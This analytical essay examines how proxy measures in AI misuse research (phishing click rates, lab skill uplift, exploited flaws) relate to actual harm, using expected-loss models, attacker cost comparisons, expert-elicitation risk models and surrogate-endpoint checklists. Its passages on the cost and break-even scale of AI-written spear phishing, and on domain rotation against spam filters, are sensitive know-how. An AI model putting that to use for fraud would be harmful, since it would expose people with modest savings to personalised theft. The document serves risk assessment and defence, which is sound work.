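If 1.4% of recorded flaws are exploited, 100,000 recorded flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, and 50,000 would include 700. If the share was the same in both years, the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled. If attackers had exploited only 700 flaws in 2026 while researchers used AI to find tens of thousands of others, the share would have fallen to 0.7%.

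The size of the increase depends on how steady the share is. If the number of flaws recorded exactly doubled while the share exploited fell from 1.5% to 1.3%, both shares would still be "near 1.4%", but the number exploited would rise by 73% instead of 100%. The number exploited for 2026 may also grow, since attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in the autumn.

These figures don't show that AI wrote the attacks, since attackers may have had more published flaws to choose from. A doubling of exploited flaws also doesn't mean twice the damage. Attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands, and some of those break-ins will do the victims very little harm. To estimate the damage from working attacks, we would need to know how many systems attackers entered, what they did there and how quickly the owners recovered.

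### Steps that no trial covers

All the participants in these trials had agreed to take part in research, and none intended to cause harm. A trial can measure whether AI makes a willing person more capable, but not how many people want to do harm or whether AI changes that number.

Active Site also gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, and did not test whether they could acquire these themselves. A real attacker would have to find suppliers, pay them and get past their checks. AI could help with these steps even if it did not help with the laboratory work.

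Persistence is another difference. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Someone working alone might give up after the first failure, or keep trying for years. RAND's finding on motivation suggests that AI could also affect persistence, because a beginner who gets through the first step may be less likely to quit. But we can't know from an eight-week trial who would have succeeded after a year.

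Finally, the participants were breaking no laws and did not have to hide their work. A real attacker has to evade the police until the work is done, and each purchase or failed attempt is a chance to get caught. Harm also requires intent, acquisition, persistence and evasion, and we can infer little about any of these from an effect on laboratory skill.

For now, the link between trial results and real outbreaks rests on expert judgement. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They therefore did not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success. The doubling also doesn't isolate the effect of the uplift, because a world in which AI helps novices that much would probably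 have changed in other ways too. The same forecasters had overestimated how many novices would complete the core tasks, with or without AI, which researchers could check within months.

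## Calculating expected loss from a proxy result

Forecasters had to guess how laboratory results relate to outbreaks because nobody has measured the steps in between. Phishing is an easier case. Researchers and companies have measured most of its steps somewhere, so we can write down what a click rate implies for losses:

expected loss = messages delivered × click rate × entry rate × takeover rate × loss per takeover

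The entry rate is the share of clickers who enter their login details, and the takeover rate is the share of those whose accounts the criminal then uses. The last factor is the average loss across all takeovers, including those in which the criminal takes nothing.

### One campaign, five outcomes

Suppose a campaign delivers 100,000 messages. All the numbers in this example are invented. At a click rate of 4%, 4,000 people click. If 40% of them enter their details, the criminal has 1,600 logins, and if 20% of those lead to a takeover, the criminal gets into 320 accounts. At an average loss of $1,000 per account, the total loss is $320,000. The other rows show what might happen once the criminal uses AI.

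| Case | Delivered | Click rate | Entry rate | Takeover rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100,000 | 4% | 40% | 20% | $320,000 |
| More clicks, later rates hold | 100,000 | 10% | 40% | 20% | $800,000 |
| More clicks, but many from curious people | 100,000 | 10% | 25% | 20% | $500,000 |
| More clicks, but defenders catch the campaign sooner | 100,000 | 10% | 40% | 5% | $200,000 |
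| Same click rate, ten times the messages | 1,000,000 | 4% | 40% | 20% | $3,200,000 |

In the third row, the original 4,000 clickers behave as before, but only 15% of the 6,000 additional clickers enter their details, which brings the overall entry rate down to 25%. In the fourth, defenders lock most of the accounts before the criminal can use them, so losses fall even though clicks rise, as in the surrogate paradox. With these click and entry rates, losses fall whenever the takeover rate drops below 8%.

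An experiment that counted clicks would show the same 2.5-fold increase in click rate for the three middle rows, although their losses differ by a factor of four. It would show no effect in the last row, where the loss is largest. A rate per recipient treats the number of recipients as fixed and leaves out what the criminal spends, whom the criminal attacks and how defenders respond.

### What the multiplication assumes

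The product is exact if every rate comes from the same campaign and each is calculated only among the people who reached the previous step. We make assumptions when we take rates from different studies, or change one rate and hold the others fixed.

In the field experiments, the share of clickers who then entered data ranged from 19% to 91%. If an evaluator has only a click rate and takes the entry rate from another study, the choice of study could change the predicted loss almost fivefold.

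Using the average loss across all recipients causes a less obvious error. Suppose half of the 100,000 recipients click 7% of the time and would lose $400 each, while the other half click 1% of the time and would lose $1,600 each. The average click rate is still 4%, and the average recipient would still lose $1,000. But most of the 320 takeovers are in the first group, so the total loss is $176,000 instead of $320,000. The formula should use the average loss among people whose accounts the criminal takes over, which can change if AI changes who falls victim.

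### What an email costs the attacker

Criminals can send more messages if each one costs less. Czybik and colleagues estimate that the 4,010 personalised emails in their university experiment cost about $120, or just under 3 cents each. Most of that was the rental price of a graphics processor. Heiding and colleagues, who used commercial models, spent about 4 cents per email. They add 1 cent for web domains, because spam filters tend to flag a domain after about 100 emails and a new one costs about $1. Neither figure includes the work of building the system.

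The university experiment also timed its human writer, so we can compare output per hour:

| | Human writer | AI on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Time per email | 7 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Emails per hour | 9 | 80 |
| Click rate, of emails sent | 24% | 10% |
| Clicks per hour | 2 | 8 |

The human's emails were much better, but the AI would get about four times as many clicks in an hour. A criminal would also find it easier to rent more processors than to recruit more skilled writers.

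### People who were not worth attacking

An attack pays, on average, if

amount taken per takeover > cost per email ÷ (click rate × entry rate × takeover rate)

We can use the click rates in the table above, with the invented entry and takeover rates of 40% and 20%, to calculate how much an attacker must make from each takeover to break even. A human writer who could otherwise earn the average US wage of $34.55 an hour would need about $210. One who could otherwise earn $2.25 an hour, the world average that Heiding and colleagues use, would need about $14. An attacker using the AI would need about $4.

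AI therefore changes the calculation most for criminals with well-paid alternatives. But time is scarce even for those on low wages. Someone who can write nine personalised emails an hour will send them to the people with the most to lose, and send everyone else generic spam. Czybik and colleagues describe AI personalisation as a middle ground between mass mailings and carefully targeted attacks. It exposes small firms and people with modest savings, who previously weren't worth seven minutes of a criminal's time, to personalised emails. A click experiment can't detect this change, because the researchers choose the recipients and email them all, whether or not a criminal would have done so.

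The new victims will often have less to steal, so sending ten times as many messages may not cause ten times the loss. If each takeover among the 900,000 additional recipients in the invented example caused an average loss of $300, the total loss would be $1.18 million instead of $3.2 million. That is still 3.7 times the original loss.

### How profitable AI phishing is

Heiding and colleagues modelled the attacker's profit. They assumed a successful attack yields $136, an industry estimate. They borrowed conversion rates from marketing, ranging from 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks, with a central value of 2.35%. Using the central value and the world average wage, they calculated a profit of $98 an hour for the AI emails and $1.20 an hour for the human expert's.

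Most of that gap comes from how Heiding and colleagues count time. They count 30 minutes of the human expert's time for every recipient, but in the experiment the same expert email went to 24 people. Spreading the 30 minutes over all 24 would raise the expert's profit to about $80 an hour. They argue, reasonably, that one text would not suit a larger and more mixed audience. The right comparison would then be with emails that a person writes individually, but they did not measure the click rate for those. They also count 15 minutes for each spam email, although a spammer can send one text to millions of people.

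The model is more useful for showing what scale an attacker needs. Building the tool took an estimated 260 hours of skilled work, worth $16,120. At the central conversion rate, the attacker recovers this after 9,878 targets. That figure is based on the 54% click rate among volunteers. With the 10% click rate from the university experiment, the attacker would need about 69,000 targets to break even, and at the lowest conversion rate each email would cost slightly more than it earned.

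Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they say probably makes their profit estimates too high. They add that large profits may last only until people adapt.

### Volume and the defender

Filters reduce the first factor in the formula, the number of messages delivered. If a criminal sends ten times as many messages but a better filter stops nine out of ten that used to get through, the number delivered returns to 100,000 and the loss returns to $320,000.

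Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs between $3 and $9. If about 1% of emails are phishing, a figure they cite, the defender pays roughly 34 to 89 cents for each phishing email screened, while the attacker pays about 5 cents to send one. Screening can still be worthwhile because the defender's goal is to avoid a loss, not to match the attacker's costs. In their test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable.

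Sending more emails can also make a campaign easier to stop. Czybik and colleagues found that the university's commercial filter caught almost none of the emails in their experiment, but they point out that the repeated sender names would have revealed the campaign once someone looked for them. A study that sends each person one email with the filter switched off cannot measure this effect.

Falling costs also matter beyond email. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports costs as low as $50 to $100 per attack and warns that less sophisticated actors will find it easier to mount attacks as costs fall. To include these actors in the expected loss, we need to estimate how many attackers there are.

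### Models that rely on expert estimates

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the whole chain. Murray and several of the co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation. They built nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method, from amateurs who send phishing emails to states engaged in espionage. Each model has the form

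expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The first two factors make up the volume that click experiments leave out. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, each estimated assuming the previous step succeeded. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general method.

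Using threat reports and past cases, the researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. To link the factors to AI test results, they then asked experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

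The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies. For that model, each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates.

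For the other eight models, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage, most of all for phishing. This result is partly due to the selection of scenarios, because the researchers kept only those in which they expected AI to help attackers. They also had no benchmark for social engineering, so the phishing estimates depend on scores in hacking exercises.

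### How wide the estimates are

For the ransomware model, where both groups gave estimates, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The human experts' average was also above the middle half of their own distribution, so a few very high values accounted for much of it.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Some human answers were also odd. One expert gave a value for a world with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they ignored the starting figure.

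In two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues identify a statistical cause as well. For quantities, they calculate the mean of an estimate as

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original range for a factor is 0.5 to 10, with a best guess of 1 and a mean of 2.4. If a simulated expert gives the same best guess but a range of 0.5 to 1.5, the mean falls to 1, and the factor appears to have dropped by more than half.

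Multiplying uncertain estimates also makes the result more uncertain than any one of them. If four estimates could each be wrong by a factor of 2, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 4 if the errors are unrelated, because some cancel, and by a factor of 16 if the errors all go the same way.

Errors in the factors seem likely to be related. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 specialists, notes that most current models treat their factors as independent. It considers this rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Estimating the relationships is laborious, because ten factors form 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by taking all the factor estimates in each simulation from the same expert, so that an expert's general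 pessimism affects every factor.

### Other ways to get from a test to a harm

Jackson, Raman and others proposed a separate approach in 2026. They start from a threshold that matters to a regulator and estimate how likely AI-enabled attacks are to cross it. Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. Unlike the SaferAI models, it includes defences explicitly. But a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other. It also needs many estimates, such as 1,024 for a single yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others.

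Yu and colleagues suggest a much simpler method, which multiplies estimated exposure (a benchmark's failure rate times how common such requests are) by the severity of the harm. They aim only for the right order of magnitude, which is sensible when severity is mostly a guess.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) skips the chain by having 272 experts directly estimate how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years. In a pilot, the researchers found that $10 billion was too low a threshold for "catastrophic" financial loss, because existing estimates already put damage above it. A survey like this can help rank risks, but it can't show what a higher test score would mean for harm.

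### Checks against events

Nobody has validated any of these models against outcomes. Jackson and colleagues contrast them with flood risk models, which insurers can check against records of past floods. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of the damage vary widely between sources.

Insurance claims offer a loose comparison. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) reports that phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud made up 17.7% of the company's incurred losses in the first half of 2024 and 85.3% in the first half of 2026. This seems to fit a model in which AI helps phishing most, but the figures are only shares of one insurer's losses. Losses from phishing and fraud could have grown 27-fold while other losses stayed the same, or other losses could have fallen by 96%. Resilience also traced none of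 its 2026 losses to an AI-specific method of attack, though that category would not include an ordinary phishing email written by AI.

In the FBI's figures, by contrast, reported losses to business email compromise, which is part of the SaferAI phishing scenario, rose by only 3% between 2023 and 2025. This doesn't refute the model either, because Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker makes full use of AI and that defences stay the same.

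Jackson and colleagues suggest checking each part of the models separately, for instance by comparing an estimated probability of success with the result of a randomised trial. RAND's hacking exercises could be used for this. But such trials test the factors on which human and simulated experts already agree. The experts disagree more about how many people attack and how much damage they do, which an experiment with volunteers doesn't measure.

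### Whether the numbers help

The case for these risk models starts with the decisions that companies and governments have to make anyway. AI companies usually add safeguards when a model passes a capability test. Murray and colleagues object that this leaves unknown how much the safeguards reduce risk and whether they are sufficient. Some laws already define risk by harm. California's SB 53 refers to events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and comparing a benchmark score with that threshold requires some model of the steps in between.

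Numbers also make disagreements more precise. Two experts who both expect AI to increase ransomware "significantly" may mean very different amounts, and it would be hard to show that either was wrong. If one predicts twice the damage and the other ten times, they can work out which factor they disagree about and look for evidence on it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

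Sceptics at the workshop doubted that the data justify such detailed models. If a model has dozens of factors and each is a guess, the detail can create a false sense of accuracy. The comparison with nuclear reactors is also weaker than it seems, because engineers know most of a reactor's parts and how they fail. Using simulated experts adds another problem, because an AI system then helps estimate the danger of AI systems.

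The sceptics are right about the totals, and Murray and colleagues largely agree, advising against using their exact figures for decisions and saying that the results are not forecasts. That caution is justified, but it weakens the argument that numbers can be shown to be wrong, because an estimate that holds only if all attackers use AI fully and no defender responds can rarely be tested fairly.

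The cyber models estimate average annual damage, but decision-makers want to know how likely damage is to exceed a given amount. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its method, describes the goal as claims about that probability. An attack that costs $100 billion once a century and one that costs $1 billion every year have the same annual average, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

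Murray and colleagues do recommend the models for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that two models can disagree about total damage and still rank the same defences in the same order. Comparison is the most promising use of the models, but it needs better inputs than eight of the nine have. If simulated experts underestimate quantities but not probabilities, as they did for ransomware, the models will understate AI's effect on the number of attacks relative to its effect on their chance of success. A company that relied on them might spend too much on making each attack harder and too little on coping with more attacks.

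Better data on volume would help more than further rounds of estimates. Workshop participants named AI companies' usage logs, which show how attackers use their models, as one existing source.

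## How to choose and report an outcome

Few studies can follow an attack all the way to the harm, but researchers can choose where to stop and explain why. A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Name the harm and the decision that the study should inform.
2. Draw the chain of steps from the first attempt to the harm.
3. Mark the steps that AI might change.
4. Choose as the main outcome the furthest step that researchers can observe ethically and that happens often enough to count.
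5. Record every step before it.
6. State the evidence for each link between that step and the harm.

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to restrict a new model's help with password-reset emails. The harm is money stolen from hijacked accounts. The decision depends on how much more criminals would steal with the new model than with the models they already have, so an existing model should write the control emails.

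The right outcome depends on the threat, so researchers should define the harm before choosing what to measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives two examples. If the worry is a lone amateur, the right outcome may be whether participants finish a procedure in a given time. If an attacker would need a certain amount of a product, researchers should measure how much of a harmless substitute participants make.

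Researchers can also decide in advance what a result would mean. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that, before the study starts, researchers ask experts and decision-makers how good the proxy is, and register what they expect each result to imply.

In the password example, the new model might change how many people click and how many enter a password. It might also help criminals use the passwords they steal. Simulated emails can't measure that, so the company would need a separate test.

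The fourth step involves a trade-off, because later steps in an attack are rarer and so need more recipients to measure. Suppose AI increases the number of people who reach each step by 50%. The table shows how many recipients each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting this increase. The first two rates come from the professional's emails in the university experiment with three lures. The last two assume, for illustration, that 20% of entries lead to a takeover and 25% of takeovers lead to a loss.

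| Outcome | Rate without AI | Recipients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 10.9% | 620 |
| Data entered | 4.8% | 1,500 |
| Account takeover | 0.96% | 8,100 |
| Loss | 0.24% | 33,000 |

Data entry is the natural choice here because a large employer can supply 3,000 recipients and nobody has to lose an account. Recording clicks as well takes almost no extra effort and shows whether the effect arises before or after the click.

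For the remaining links, researchers can use medicine's three levels of evidence. Company records show that some stolen passwords lead to account takeovers, which is an association among individuals. No experiment shows that an AI tool collecting more passwords also causes more takeovers, so the study should say that it lacks trial-level evidence.

### Measuring further along the chain

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) shows how to record data entry safely. A Swiss company sent three simulated phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees and recorded who clicked and who submitted the fake login form, but stored nothing they typed. The researchers counted only submissions as failures, because people often open a page to inspect it. They acknowledge that their count may be too high, because some employees may have entered made-up passwords.

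The page could check whether the username belongs to the recipient and send the researchers only a yes or no. Checking the password too would be more informative, but the study would then handle working credentials, which a flaw in the page could expose.

The employees did not know about the study, and an ethics board waived informed consent. The researchers justified this by saying that advance warning would change behaviour, that employees already expected such tests and faced no serious consequences, and that everyone would get an explanation afterwards. Employees then had 60 days to withdraw their data, and 14 did. In the 15-month company study by Lain and colleagues, employees knew that the company ran phishing exercises, but they did not give informed consent and were not debriefed.

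Studies often describe the experiment to volunteers only vaguely when asking for consent. *Users really do respond to smishing* (2022), on phishing by text message, recruited people for a study of how well text messages convey information. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the preprint on the 101 volunteers, similarly left out details, which it defends as necessary to avoid suspicion. Both studies debriefed participants afterwards, but debriefing does not always undo the harm. *Abusing Phone Numbers and Cross-Application Features for Crafting Targeted Attacks* (2015) used role-play instead, citing an earlier study whose participants were furious when they learned the truth.

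Anonymous counts don't remove every privacy problem. In a scenario from *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025), a university records logins anonymously but trains a language model on its staff's emails to write the phishing messages. Full anonymity also prevents researchers from linking a person's click to their password. The Swiss company solved this by giving each employee a random identifier and withholding the names from the researchers.

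Test accounts, refundable payments and links to bank records could take studies further, though these are proposals rather than established practice.

Researchers could give each volunteer an email account with nothing private in it, send phishing emails there, and try to log in with whatever the volunteer types. This would show whether a stolen login gets past a second login step. The volunteers and the email provider would have to agree to the break-in beforehand. People would probably guard such an account less carefully than their own, so the results would be better for comparing AI-written emails with human-written ones than for estimating real takeover rates.

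Decoy accounts like Google's can instead show what real criminals do with a password. A criminal could use the decoy to write to strangers, so researchers would have to block outgoing mail. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) considers deceiving machines less troubling than deceiving people, but argues that no deception is justified if it significantly harms bystanders.

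Donation experiments already measure whether people will give up money, but they supply the money first. A scam study could go further by letting volunteers pay a small sum of their own and then refunding it. Volunteers would have to agree in advance that the study might involve payments. Even a short delay in the refund could make someone miss a bill, so the researchers would need to keep payments small and return them immediately. They would also need legal advice, because taking money under a false pretext might count as fraud even if they return it.

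To measure actual losses, a bank could sort phishing campaigns by whether AI wrote the messages, then count the thefts among customers who visited each group's phishing pages. If the bank did this itself and released only totals, researchers would never see a customer's records. But the customers would not have agreed to take part, so an ethics board would have to decide whether the bank could use their data this way.

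A bank that knows a customer is in danger has to intervene, which prevents some of the losses the study is meant to count, so the outcome should include attempted thefts that the bank blocked. The financial company in *Sunrise to Sunset* kept its loss figures secret, so researchers should secure the right to publish before they start. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can guarantee this right, but researchers who depend on a company for data may not be able to insist on it.

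### What the surrogate checklists require

Medicine has two checklists for trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) lists nine items for the protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* lists 11 items for the final report. Nearly 200 people from 30 countries, including researchers, regulators and patient representatives, helped select the items.

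Neither checklist forbids an unvalidated surrogate. Researchers only have to state what evidence exists, or that there is none. The main items translate easily to a phishing study that measures data entry:

| Checklist item | What the phishing study could state |
|---|---|
| The surrogate and the target | Data entry on a fake login page stands in for money stolen |
| Why the study uses a surrogate | Real theft would harm participants and be too rare to count |
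| Alternatives considered (protocol only) | Clicks, which are more frequent but include curious people |
| Evidence of validity in this setting | No experiment has measured AI's effect on both data entry and theft |
| Whether the sample size reflects an effect large enough to predict the target | No, because nobody has established a surrogate threshold effect |
| Whether the design could miss harm | Yes, if AI also makes stolen passwords more useful |
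| Plans to check the target | A follow-up with test accounts, or no plans |
| Whether participants knew about the surrogate before enrolling | No, because telling them would have revealed the test |

The checklists illustrate the easily overlooked item on setting with a trial of renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by acting on the nerves around the kidneys. Meta-analyses of drug trials support blood pressure as a surrogate, but the checklists' example answer adds that researchers still need evidence for the procedure. Similarly, evidence from mass-mailed phishing would not automatically apply to personalised emails.

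Manyara and colleagues recommend recording the target outcome even if the trial is too small to test it properly. In a trial of venetoclax for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, the drug delayed progression of the disease but increased deaths. The investigators discovered this and ended the trial early because they had also counted deaths. A phishing study with test accounts could also record takeovers of those accounts, even if it had only enough participants to compare how often people entered their data.

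Few medical researchers do everything the checklists ask. Only 27% of cardiovascular trials with a surrogate as the main outcome led to later trials that checked the target outcome. The checklists' developers could not find a published example of researchers telling participants that a trial relied on a surrogate.

### Guidelines for AI trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, organises 33 guidelines under five principles:

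- **Construct validity:** whether the outcome measures what researchers claim it measures.
- **Internal validity:** whether AI caused the difference.
- **External validity:** which people, tasks and settings the result applies to.
- **Statistical conclusion validity:** whether the data support the size and certainty of the claimed effect.
- **Transparency, repeatability and verification:** whether others can check and repeat the work.

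An outcome can lack construct validity because it covers only the part of a task that AI makes easier, or because AI raises the score through something irrelevant, such as fluent wording. Click counts may have both problems, since they leave out everything that happens after someone clicks the link and include people who were merely curious.

But good construct validity doesn't make an outcome a good proxy for harm. A study that claims only to measure clicks, and measures them accurately, has good construct validity even if clicks don't predict losses. The guidelines partly address this by having researchers write down the causal pathway from AI to the outcome, their assumptions, and the ways the pathway could fail. The surrogate checklists go further by calling for evidence that effects on the outcome predict effects on the target.

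The guidelines also call for one main outcome, or a combination with weights fixed in advance, and set a threshold of P < 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. In the earlier example, detecting a 50% increase in data entry would take 2,600 recipients per group instead of 1,500.

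This can lead researchers to choose outcomes further from harm. In the university experiment, GPT-4's advantage on the eclipse email had a P value of about 0.0003 for clicks but 0.01 for data entry, so only the effect on clicks meets the stricter threshold. The guidelines do allow a looser threshold for replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. They also call for effect sizes and confidence intervals, which are more useful than either threshold for judging whether a dangerous effect is still possible.

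Most existing studies would struggle to meet the guidelines, which suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting effects of that size would take roughly 330 to 590 participants in total at the 0.005 threshold, but the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants. Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research.

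Practitioners interviewed in July and August 2025 described problems that can distort a result whether or not the proxy predicts harm. One noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. Another expected cheating in control groups, because people can easily open a chatbot, whereas patients on placebo can rarely obtain the drug being tested. Practitioners suggested using a fixed version of the model, lending participants restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty after the study so that participants could admit to using AI.

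Some practitioners also worried about how others use the results. A trial measures what people can do with AI today, but a company about to release a model needs to know what they could do after years of practice.

### Pooling experiments

By the earlier estimate, even a simple test for a trial-level association between clicks and entries might take 26 experiments. Research groups could share the work if they agreed on a few things in advance.

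First, phishing studies would need to use the same definitions. A click could mean a visit by a person, not an automated scanner, and data entry could mean submitting a form with the recipient's username. The studies would calculate every rate as a share of emails sent and report deliveries separately.

Each group would then publish counts for every step, lure and arm of the experiment (AI or control), rather than only percentages or a combined result. This would also help with correlated errors. Everyone who enters data has also clicked, so within one arm the correlation between the errors in the two rates is

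√[ e(1 − c) / (c(1 − e)) ]

where c is the click rate and e is the entry rate, both as shares of recipients. For GPT-4's eclipse email, with rates of 10.3% and 4.2%, the correlation is about 0.6. Anyone with the counts can calculate this and correct the trial-level association for it, without seeing data on individuals.

The pool should include every registered experiment, whatever it finds. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, there were three that practitioners did not expect to be published, for commercial or security reasons. If companies withhold their most alarming results, the published studies could make a proxy look better or worse than it is.

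Clicks and password entries don't show what happens afterward, so the groups could follow a random sample of cases to the end. A provider might trace 1,000 randomly chosen stolen passwords to find out how many led to an account takeover. If 20% did, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Comparing 500 passwords from AI-written campaigns with 500 from others would give a margin of about 5 points on the difference. The sample needs to be random because investigators otherwise tend to examine the most serious cases, which makes the average stolen password look more dangerous than it is.

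### Whether to act on an unvalidated proxy

Companies and governments can't always wait for 26 experiments. The case for acting sooner is strongest when the possible harm is severe and the precaution is cheap. A precaution is worth taking, on average, if

probability that the danger is real × loss prevented > cost of the precaution

Suppose a proxy result suggests a danger that would cause $25 million in losses, and a $1 million safeguard would prevent them. The safeguard is worth adopting if the chance that the danger is real is above 4%, which is far less certainty than a regulator would want before accepting a surrogate outcome.

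Regulators also rely on a proxy when they grant accelerated drug approval, but they often don't get the proof they expect later. According to CONSORT-Surrogate, only 45% of the cancer drug approvals in one analysis had a later analysis of overall survival. An AI safeguard based on a proxy should therefore have a review date and a named study that could show it to be unnecessary.

There are also good arguments against acting on proxies. They can direct money to the wrong defences. A company that judges its risk by click rates may pay for more phishing training when its largest losses come from false payment requests that contain no link. Proxies may also exaggerate effects. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which medical trials with surrogate outcomes typically reported effects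 46% larger than trials with outcomes that matter directly to patients.

Noise is also a problem if a rule depends on the observed result. A policy might require more safeguards whenever a trial like Active Site's finds that AI at least doubles the success rate. With 76 people per group and a 6.6% success rate without AI, the trial would trigger the safeguards about 18% of the time even if AI had no effect. If AI really doubled the success rate, the trial would fail to trigger them about 45% of the time.

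I think false reassurance is the most serious objection. A mistaken all-clear may lead a company to remove a safeguard that was working, whereas a mistaken precaution wastes money but is usually reversible. The formula above can justify a precaution on weak evidence, but not treating a null result on an unvalidated proxy as proof of safety.

### When an early step limits the harm

An early step can provide reassurance if nobody can cause the harm without passing through it. In that case,

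number of harms with AI ≤ number who reach the step with AI

If an AI-written campaign gets 400 clicks, and a victim can lose money only after clicking, at most 400 recipients can lose money.

This limits the total harm but not the effect of AI. If a campaign gets 400 clicks with or without AI, AI could raise the number of victims from 2 to as many as 400 by making the steps after the click more effective. Finding no effect on clicks therefore doesn't show that AI has no effect on losses. The limit is useful only if the number of people who reach the step is acceptably small.

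The outcome metric also has to count everyone who could be harmed, including the contacts of users whose accounts were hijacked, even though those contacts never received the original email. A limit on the number of victims does not limit the money lost, because one victim can lose a very large sum.

The participants must also do at least as well as real attackers would. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that when a trial is meant to find the most a model can do, most of the experts interviewed wanted participants to have training in AI or experience with it. Participants may also need a model without its usual safeguards. Training both the AI group and the control group keeps the effect of the training separate from the effect of AI. Even then, a small trial can't rule out a low success rate. If none of 100 participants reaches a step, the true success rate could still be about 3%, which matters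 if thousands of people might try.

Most importantly, attackers must have no way around the step. The number of clicks does not limit total fraud losses, because a criminal can instead phone the victim or ask for a bank transfer by email. Even a step that looks necessary may not be, as with the virus production milestone in the Active Site trial.

A limit can also disappear when the technology changes. In RAND's hacking exercises, novices were limited by their ability to follow a chatbot's advice because they had to carry out each step themselves. Once an agent could complete the exercises itself, novices no longer needed that ability.
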